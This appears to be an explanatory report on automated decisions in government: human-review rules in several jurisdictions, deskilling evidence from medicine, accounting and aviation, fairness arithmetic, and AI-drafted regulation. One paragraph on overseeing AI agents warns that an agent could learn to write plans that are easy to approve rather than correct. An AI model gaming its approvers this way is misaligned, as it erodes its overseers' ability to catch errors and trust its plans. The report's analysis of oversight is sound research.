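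The argument is fairly good for the arrest, because the agent has new information by then. It is weaker for the decision to send officers, which Froude says can have a significant effect on a migrant even without an arrest. The memorandum's wording also weakens the department's general position, because an output can be *a* principal basis for a decision without being the only one. Showing that officials don't "fully" rely on the output therefore doesn't settle the matter. Whether each tool qualifies depends on what officials learn independently before they act. For an app that suggests whom to deport, the department would need to show what agents check besides the app.

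Memorandum M-25-21 no longer requires a department to assess a system's impact or offer an appeal once the department concludes that its reviewers make the real decisions. This gives the department a reason to overestimate how much its reviewers decide.

### Canada's graded directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to most federal departments, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that decide alone, so adding a reviewer doesn't take a system outside the rules. Before launch, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. The software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

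This concentrates officials' time on the cases where a mistake does the most harm. Its weakness is that departments grade their own systems, as in the US, although Canadian departments must publish the results. The directive also has no test of how well the person at Level III checks the software, so a signature that might fail the British test could still formally satisfy the directive.

### One refused claim

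Suppose software refuses the woman's housing claim and no caseworker sees it. To compare the rules, assume that each set covers both the office and the system, and that the American agency agrees that the system counts as high-impact.

| Rules | Who must be told? | Who may demand a person? | What must that person be able to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The claimant, including the logic and consequences | The claimant | Reconsider the decision and, under regulators' guidance, change it |
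| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The claimant, that the office uses high-risk AI; she can request an explanation | Nobody, but the office must assign an overseer | Understand, disregard or override the output, and stop the system |
| UK rules | The claimant, about the decision | The claimant | Intervene after hearing her case; the Act gives no list of powers |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No separate duty to notify her; benefits law may require it | The claimant, through an appeal | Review the decision on appeal |
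| Canadian directive | The claimant, with an explanation that depends on the level | Nobody at Levels I and II, beyond ordinary appeals; at III and IV a person must decide anyway | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV |

Most benefit systems also allow an ordinary appeal, whether a person or software made the decision. The rules on automation mainly help the claimant learn that software was involved and get a person to review the decision sooner. She would be best protected in the EU after December 2027, if the office's software counts as AI. She could then demand human review under the GDPR, and the AI Act would require the office to have trained staff with the authority to override the system. But none of these rules specifically requires the reviewer to look at the payslip. A reviewer who sees only the monthly total that the software used could hear the claimant's objection, have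 full authority to reverse the refusal, and still confirm it.

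## What happens to human skill when people stop deciding?

Most plans for automation keep people in reserve to hear appeals, watch a screen or take over if the software breaks down. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act has no rule on how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

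The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the ordinary cases and leaves people the rare ones it can't handle, but people learn to handle rare cases by working through ordinary ones. A caseworker who has read thousands of payslips notices when one looks odd. As the software improves, she gets less practice and is less prepared for the difficult cases that still need her.

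She could be unprepared for several reasons. If she has stopped reading payslips, her skill may have *decayed*. If she joined after the software arrived, she may never have formed the skill. *Deskilling* usually means losing skill through lack of practice, though some researchers also use it for skill that never forms. Even if she has the skill, she may not know which claims the software had decided when it failed, or which letters it had sent. Researchers call knowledge of what is currently going on *situation awareness*. An office can train people before a failure, but they have to work out the situation afresh each time.

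### Doctors looking for polyps

The most discussed evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a tool in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. They compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that they averaged 28 years of experience.

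Critics object that the study included only 19 doctors, in one country, and compared different patients before and after. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. Other differences could have lowered it. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, and a doctor in a hurry can miss growths without having lost any skill.

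The study's other measures did not fall significantly, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, a more serious kind, did not change, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate decline. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, and others, described the study as generating a hypothesis for proper trials to test.

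A larger Norwegian study found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
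|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. But the experienced doctors had gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose a skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, and they were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

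Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling may therefore fade once people go back to working alone. But if an agency's software suddenly broke, its staff would at first be in the same position as the Polish doctors, still used to having help.

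The case for skill decay among doctors is plausible but unproven. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), which defends another long-running colonoscopy study, reports that doctors maintained their detection performance with no sign of deskilling, but also urges caution. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI.

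### Accountants who lost their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer picture of what happens when an organisation has to go back to manual work. It reports interviews with staff at a Finnish accounting firm about software that had handled clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, for seven years. The software calculated how much value each asset lost every year, which is difficult in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same asset differently. The software was reliable, and the accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

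In 2015 the firm dropped the software to simplify its IT systems. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why figures did not match. The accountants had left out an adjustment because the old software had always made it automatically, and some had not known it was necessary. The firm had to hire consultants from the software's supplier to trace the errors.

The firm had taken some precautions. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Managers had also assigned one employee to keep up with the rules and teach colleagues, but that person left soon after the change. Recovering the lost skills took a lot of deliberate work. The accountants studied tax law and worked backwards from old spreadsheets to see how the software had reached its results, and the firm made training compulsory. The accountants' skills were clearly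 improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm stopped using the software. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations often expect lost abilities to return by themselves when they withdraw a system.

This evidence comes from one firm, and nobody tested the accountants before and after. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, identified only three people who had used both the old and new systems. Some of the trouble came from a poor handover, since even a highly skilled accountant could miss a step she didn't know the software had been doing. But a government agency that withdraws a system in a hurry could easily have the same problem.

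### Skills that newcomers never form

One of the Finnish accountants had started around the time the software arrived and never fully learned to manage fixed assets by hand. Never learning a skill could be a bigger problem than losing it, because someone who once had a skill can usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it. The problem also gets worse as experienced staff retire.

People can still learn while using AI, but how they use it matters. In a randomised trial with 52 programmers, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well people learned an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). On average, those with an AI assistant understood the library less well afterwards, but those who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who left the work to it. The trial measured short-term learning of one tool, so it doesn't show what years of AI use would do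 to a profession.

A medical study of only six doctors provides a counterexample. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The result is plausible despite the small sample, because a marker on the screen can show a trainee a growth she would have missed.

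In all these cases the learner was still doing the task. A programmer with an assistant reads at least some of the code, and a trainee doctor with AI still moves the camera and looks at the bowel. If software decides housing claims alone, a new employee may never see a payslip and has no chance to learn from the software's answers. An agency that removes people from decisions therefore has to create another way to teach what employees used to learn by doing the job.

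### Taking over halfway through

Airlines have dealt with these problems for longer than most organisations. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested pilots in a simulator and found that their hand flying had held up fairly well, but their mental skills had declined more, including keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Wider research cited by Gan and Gan also shows that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones when they don't practise. This is a bad sign for offices and courts, where nearly all the work is mental.

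Recent practice also seems to matter more than long experience. Among 126 airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent flying predicted how well pilots flew a manual landing approach better than total flying hours did. The study compared pilots without changing how much they practised, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

A pilot who takes over from the autopilot also has to find out quickly what it was doing. People who supervise AI agents can face the same difficulty several times a day. An agent handling the housing claim might take several steps before asking a caseworker to approve the next one, and she has to work out what it has already done before she can answer sensibly.

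Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, so people start approving requests without paying much attention. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. As people follow fewer of the details, they find it harder to spot problems. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, since an agent could learn to write plans that are easy to approve instead of correct if developers count every approval as a success and use it to train the next version.

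One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge results from search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. This is a real difference, but their evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of ability is weaker than their slogan suggests. Much of it consists of users' own accounts and early studies. Margondai and colleagues note that one of these, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, was small and that a published comment has identified problems with its analysis. It is more plausible that a tired supervisor loses track of what an agent is doing, since this requires no permanent loss of skill.

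### Why a better checker can leave people less able

Gan and Gan's model shows how people could lose their skills even in an organisation that plans ahead and counts all the harm its errors cause.

In the model, an automated checker and human reviewers both look for errors. The organisation decides how much to spend on keeping the reviewers' skills up, through training or by reserving some routine work for practice. The chance of catching an error depends on the total evidence available, which has three parts: what an untrained person could see, what skill adds, and what the checker adds. If reviewers may wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, then

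*share of errors caught = Φ(√(untrained + skill + checker) − 1.645)*

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve, and 1.645 is the value that corresponds to the 5% limit.

Extra evidence helps much less when there is already plenty. Suppose reviewers' skill is worth 0.48 units and an untrained person's evidence is worth 0.25. With a weak checker worth 2.25 units, training that adds one unit of skill raises the share of errors caught from 53% to 64%. With a strong checker worth 16 units, the same training raises it only from 99.3% to 99.5%, so a sensible manager would probably spend the money on something else. But if the checker were unavailable, the training would raise the share from 21.5% to 37%.

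Gan and Gan simulated organisations with three different checkers. The figures below are illustrative results from the model, not measurements of real organisations.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
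| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker catches almost every error until the checker fails, and then misses nearly four in five. It begins rebuilding its staff's skills at once and has almost caught up after ten periods.

The organisation with the strong checker may still have made the right choice. In the simulation, the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, yet over the long run this organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. If every error does the same amount of harm, the stronger checker is worth having despite its outages. The argument for keeping more human skill in reserve is that errors can be more common or more serious when the checker fails. For example, a change in benefit law could make the software unreliable and bring in many unfamiliar claims in the same week.

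Public agencies also have a weaker incentive to prepare than the organisations in the table. When Gan and Gan assumed that an organisation with the medium checker bore only 30% of the harm from its errors, it kept much less skill and caught 23% of errors when the checker failed, instead of 50%. When a benefits department wrongly refuses a claim, nearly all of the harm falls on the claimant, who may lose her flat.

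The result depends on people and software being able to substitute for each other. If a tool makes expert judgement more valuable, an organisation may want to keep more of it. The risk score in the child protection trial, for example, may have made workers better at judging new allegations while giving them less practice at assessing a family's history. The result also depends on the organisation noticing when its checker fails. Michigan let MiDAS run for almost two years, and even highly skilled staff might not have known that they needed to take over.

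### Why retraining comes too late

Decisions continue while people are being retrained, which makes it difficult for a manager to let skills fade and rely on retraining if the software fails.

Suppose a benefits office needs the equivalent of 100 skilled caseworkers to cope without its software. Without practice, it loses 10% of its skill each month, and new training takes four months to have any effect. If it starts with 100, it has the equivalent of 90 after one month, 81 after two and 73 after three. To avoid falling below 100 before the training begins to help, it must start with about 137. These are Gan and Gan's example figures, applied to caseworkers.

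The requirement could be lower, because caseworkers regain some skill by doing the work during the failure, and the office may be able to borrow staff from elsewhere or have trainees who are about to finish. But training that ends in the fourth month comes too late to help a family that the office wrongly refused in the first month.

An office that has kept too little skill can still reduce the damage by being more cautious. Gan and Gan calculate that if reviewers at the organisation with the strong checker flagged 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure rather than 21.5%. A benefits office could do this by holding back more proposed refusals for a second look, which would slow it down but require no extra training. It could also stop issuing refusals and keep paying existing claimants until the software worked again.

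### When it is safe to lose a skill

People have always dropped skills that technology made unnecessary. Few drivers of automatic cars need to know how to change gear by hand, and keeping up a useless skill takes time from learning something better. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about colonoscopy. They prefer the term "skill reallocation" because a doctor who no longer scans every frame for polyps may pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is unavailable or wrong.

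Research on calculators partly supports them. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. But those students had a teacher who could still make them practise. Margondai and colleagues also cite a review linking older people's use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, but that is little help in judging whether a caseworker can still read a payslip.

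People can let obsolete skills go where nobody will need them as a fallback. Before an agency allows this, it should be able to show that its decisions can wait until the software is repaired, or that another system that doesn't have the same fault can take over. A parking office could probably stop issuing fines for a month without hurting anyone. An office that pays people's rent could not simply stop, although it could continue existing payments.

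Even when a system is reliable, people may still need the old skill to decide appeals, check whether the software is still accurate, and tell programmers what a new law requires. The Finnish firm could buy that knowledge from its software supplier, but a government that lets its own expertise go and relies on a supplier may lose some control over the system. A department may not need every caseworker to keep the skill, but it does need enough people who have it and don't work for the supplier.

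### Minimum practice

In some industries, regulations require people to keep practising. In the United States, an airline pilot may serve on a type of aircraft only after making at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days. The rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

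These rules track how much people practice and test them at intervals, but they don't guarantee that people have enough skill for a particular emergency. Encouraging practice without tracking it does even less to ensure skill. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

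Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations copy three features of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular test without the software, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on hours.

Benefit officers could practise without the software fairly easily. They work mostly from documents, so they can use closed cases without putting a claimant at risk, whereas a doctor practising without AI might miss a real patient's polyp. An office with 20 officers could ask each of them to decide one old claim a week from the original payslips and bank statements, without seeing the software's answer. That would be about 1,000 claims a year, which at two hours each would take roughly one full-time employee's hours. Nobody knows whether one claim a week is enough, so the office would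 have to test its officers and adjust the number.

The tests should mix planted errors, such as redundancy pay wrongly counted as ordinary wages, with plenty of correct decisions, so that an officer can't get full marks by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan estimate that even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases give only a rough measure of skill, so an office would learn more from its officers' combined results than from ranking individuals. Using combined results would also make the tests less like surveillance, which Mitchell and colleagues recognise as a risk of monitoring reviewers. Officers would also need occasional practice at interviewing claimants, because they can't practise that on closed files.

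Judges are harder to test. A court that uses risk scores could ask judges to record their decision in a random sample of bail cases before they see the score. This would keep them in practice and show how often they change their minds after seeing it. But a test needs correct answers, and as in the New York bail study, the court would have them only for defendants whom judges had released. A judge could also predict perfectly and still decide badly, because bail involves deciding how much risk justifies locking someone up. Suspending a judge for a low test score could threaten judicial independence, so other judges would probably have to run any supervised return.

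For both groups, the main obstacle may be staffing. Minimum practice works only if an agency still employs people who can practise, and many agencies automate because they are already short of staff. An agency that cannot afford to keep skilled people in reserve should not make human takeover its emergency plan. It should instead decide which payments will continue and which refusals will wait, and test that plan before an emergency.

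## Are automated decisions and policies more objective than human ones?

Automated decisions depend on human choices, though people who call them objective may mean that software is more consistent than officials, or that it has no prejudices or political aims of its own. People choose what the software should predict, which records it is trained on, and how much certainty to require before it acts against someone. Any of these choices can put one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Policymaking consists mostly of judgments about what matters and how much.

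### How bias gets into a decision

The best-known case of a badly chosen goal is an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital.

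The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict what each patient's care would cost. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

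The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need, and the hospital would have found nothing wrong if it had checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs.

Records can introduce bias even when the goal is right. Suppose a benefits office trains a fraud model on its past investigations. If investigators used to look harder at one neighbourhood, they will have found more fraud there, and the model will give people who live there higher risk scores. The office then sends more investigators to the same streets, and the fraud they find seems to confirm the scores. Deleting the address may not help, because other facts in the file can reveal roughly where someone lives. Collecting more data may not help either. As Susienka points out, the more widespread an injustice is, the more likely a model is to learn it from the records.

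The threshold is a value choice even if the scores are perfect. Suppose a score *q* is the probability that a housing claim is invalid, and the office thinks a wrong refusal is *k* times as bad as a wrong payment. Paying does harm with probability *q*. Refusing does harm with probability 1 − *q*, and the harm is *k* times as great. Refusing is therefore the better choice only if *q* is greater than *k*(1 − *q*), which means

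*q > k ÷ (1 + k)*

An office that considers wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one equally bad should refuse any claim with a score above 50%. If it considers a wrong refusal five times as bad, it should refuse only above 83%, and if 20 times as bad, only above 95%. The first office would refuse a claimant with a score of 70% and the other two would pay, although all three use the same model. An office cannot determine this ratio, *k*, from data, however much it collects. A bank might reasonably turn away many reliable borrowers to avoid a few bad ones, but a housing office that used the bank's threshold would leave families homeless.

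### Why one system cannot satisfy every measure of fairness

Some American courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both sides' figures were largely right.

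Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict follows from arithmetic. For any group of people whom a tool either flags as high risk or does not flag, there are four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who will reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who will reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of future reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
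- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − *FNR*) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* wrong ones, so multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

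*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with the same positive predictive value (*PPV*) and false negative rate (*FNR*) for both must have different false positive rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. For example, the false positive rates must differ if the tool is right about 80% of the people it flags in each group and misses 30% of the reoffenders in each.

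| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Will reoffend | 1,000 (50%) | 400 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Will not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

An innocent member of Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of Group B. The court could equalise the false positive rates at 17.5% by flagging more people in Group B. If the tool still missed 30% of reoffenders, it would flag 280 people in Group B correctly and 280 wrongly, so a flag would be right only 50% of the time for Group B, compared with 80% for Group A. No one in Group A would benefit. The court could instead lower Group A's false positive rate to 4.4% while keeping flags 80% reliable, but the tool would then catch only 17.5% of Group A's reoffenders instead of 70%.

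Someone has to choose which measure to equalise. A judge may want a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, whereas a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The base rates can also be wrong. Courts see arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest Group A more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 50% and 20% comes from policing.

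The same arithmetic applies to human decisions. A judge who is equally reliable about both groups, by the same two measures, will have unequal false positive rates. The conflict exists without software, but software produces the figures that reveal it, and its designers have to decide how to respond.

### Amsterdam's fair fraud model

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair system for checking welfare applications. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because its tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that counted foreign nationality against them.

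The city's model, Smart Check, scored applications to help officials decide which ones to investigate. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a kind of model whose workings people can inspect, and the city consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients.

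When the developers tested the model, it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, although nationality was not one of its inputs. They gave some past cases more weight in training, and the gap largely disappeared. When the city ran a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women too often. It also did little to help the city find the applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it later that year.

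The pilot was fairly small, so chance could explain some of the reversal. But it shows that fixing a bias in old records does not guarantee fairness for later applicants. The city did at least test the model before relying on it, and stopped when the results were poor.

Some welfare recipients on the council objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and an equal false positive rate would not have resolved that objection. Dropping the model did not make the process fair either. Caseworkers still had to choose whom to investigate, and nobody can check them for bias by rerunning their decisions with one fact changed.

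### Human bias is harder to find and fix

A fair comparison has to include the bias in human decisions, which can be large. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than otherwise similar applicants with distinctively white names. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated that discrimination by bail judges caused about two-thirds of the gap between the release rates of white and Black defendants in New York City.

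The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the health algorithm study and an earlier study of job applications, argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The job application study took years and thousands of invented applicants to show that employers discriminated, and even then it could not show that any particular recruiter had. To find the algorithm's bias, the researchers needed only its scores and the patients' records. They then worked with its developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

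This is a strong argument for software that outsiders can examine. The health researchers had an unusual amount of data, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients. A claimant with only a refusal letter can't do that analysis, and a company may keep its model secret. A correction also has to work on new cases, and the one in Amsterdam did not. If many agencies buy the same biased model, someone wrongly rejected by one may have nowhere else to go.

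An automated decision can be less biased than a human one, and an agency can find out whether it is by comparing the two. The agency first has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, because software can remove one bias and leave another, as the fair adviser did in the European Commission's experiment.

### In policymaking, the weights are the decision

An institution can check whether software wrongly refused a housing claim, because the claimant either met the rules or did not. A policy sets those rules, so there is often no equally definite standard for judging the policy itself.

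A road safety rule might cost $100 million and prevent nine deaths a year. American agencies compare such costs and benefits by putting a dollar value on preventing a death. If that value is $10 million, the benefits are $90 million and the rule fails, but at $13 million they are $117 million and it passes. Economists can estimate how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, but that doesn't settle whether a government should value lives that way, or whether it should give more weight to children or to people who had no choice about the risk.

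This kind of choice matters even more for policies with distant benefits. A benefit worth $1 billion in 50 years is worth $228 million today if the agency discounts the future at 3% a year, but only $34 million at 7%. Long-standing White House guidance has told agencies to show results at both rates.

An AI system could do these calculations quickly for thousands of rules and might forecast the deaths more accurately than officials. But if it also chooses the value of a life and the discount rate, it is making policy, and that is hard to detect from its final recommendation alone.

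### The American deregulation tool

The US government has already tried using AI to choose which rules to abolish. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk unofficially led in early 2025, built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, citing The Washington Post, describes a DOGE presentation stating that about 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal rules "can be deleted". Agencies were to use the tool to draw up lists by 1 September 2025, and DOGE would combine them into a "delete list" of half of all federal regulations. Staff would review the tool's suggestions before anything became final.

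The tool looked for rules that the law no longer required. Choosing that test was a large policy decision, though it sounds technical. Congress often allows an agency to make rules without ordering it to, so a rule that no statute requires may still prevent accidents or fraud. An official who asked which rules save the most lives for their cost could get a very different list from the same rules. DOGE had also named the 50% figure as its target before the agencies finished their reviews.

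The best evidence about how the tool worked comes from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, or more than 100 every working day. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom of information requests. They concern a version called SweetREX, which would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would then review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

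DOGE told HUD staff that they would stay in control at every step and that the tool would save them at least 90% of the time rulemaking takes. But it wrote in its instructions that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case", and that anyone who disagreed should give reasons in a spreadsheet. Staff had the final say, but the default favoured deletion because keeping a rule took more work. With more than 100 sections a day to consider, a tired reviewer would have let many deletions through.

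Supporters have a reasonable case. The Western Journal, drawing on The Washington Post, quotes James Burnham, DOGE's former chief attorney, who called AI "one logical strategy" for advancing the president's agenda in the time available. An elected president is entitled to want fewer rules, and a tool that finds obsolete ones could save the public a lot of trouble. A HUD employee cited in the same report found that the tool made some errors but also caught mistakes by the people who wrote the rules.

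Critics doubt that a language model can do the legal analysis. Under the HUD documents, the model had to judge rules against *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that stopped judges from deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the decision only vaguely describes the ways Congress can give agencies authority, so a model could not apply it reliably. This objection may weaken as models get better at legal reasoning, but a better model would still have started from the assumption that rules should be eliminated.

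DOGE's estimate of the time saved also looks doubtful. In its presentation, DOGE claimed that staff needed about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments on a proposed rule, and that the tool would cut this to 2.4 hours. Thirty-six hours allows about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is possible only if nearly all the comments are copies of the same few letters, as sometimes happens in organised campaigns. The former official said that reviewing comments often took weeks.

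It is unclear what the tool has changed, and the plan to delete half of all rules is much better documented than any deletions that followed. The documents do not show that HUD rescinded or rewrote any rule because of SweetREX, and neither does the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. HUD's inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. According to Engadget, DOGE claimed that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already used AI for deregulation.

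### Writing new rules

Other officials want AI to draft regulations. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to notes of a meeting, he told colleagues "We want good enough" and said they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

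The month before, a presenter had told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He gave it a topic from the audience, and it produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the text of the rule was missing. Another remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into these documents' preambles "word salad".

In a rule's preamble, an agency gives its reasons, answers objections and explains why it rejected the alternatives. Like an AI-written refusal letter, an AI-written preamble can be fluent even if nobody has thought through the decision behind it. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that AI could make agencies' justifications look better without giving the public better decisions, unless agencies have to answer for results. Caputo, whose more hopeful view of AI in government Broughel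 was criticising, agrees that agencies need the right incentives.

The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, so a mistake could kill people. Mike Horton, formerly its acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to catch mistakes. But slow rulemaking can also lead to deaths if it delays a useful safety standard. Two senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they were sceptical of the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

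In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a policy counsel at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, suggests treating a language model like a diligent junior employee. It can summarise research, set out competing views and find weak points in a draft, as long as staff can check its output with less effort than doing the work themselves. A lawyer can check whether a model has read one court case correctly, but checking its claim that a rule fits every relevant case would mean doing the research again. For public comments, Ascher suggests testing a model on old rulemakings by comparing its summaries with what staff found at the time.

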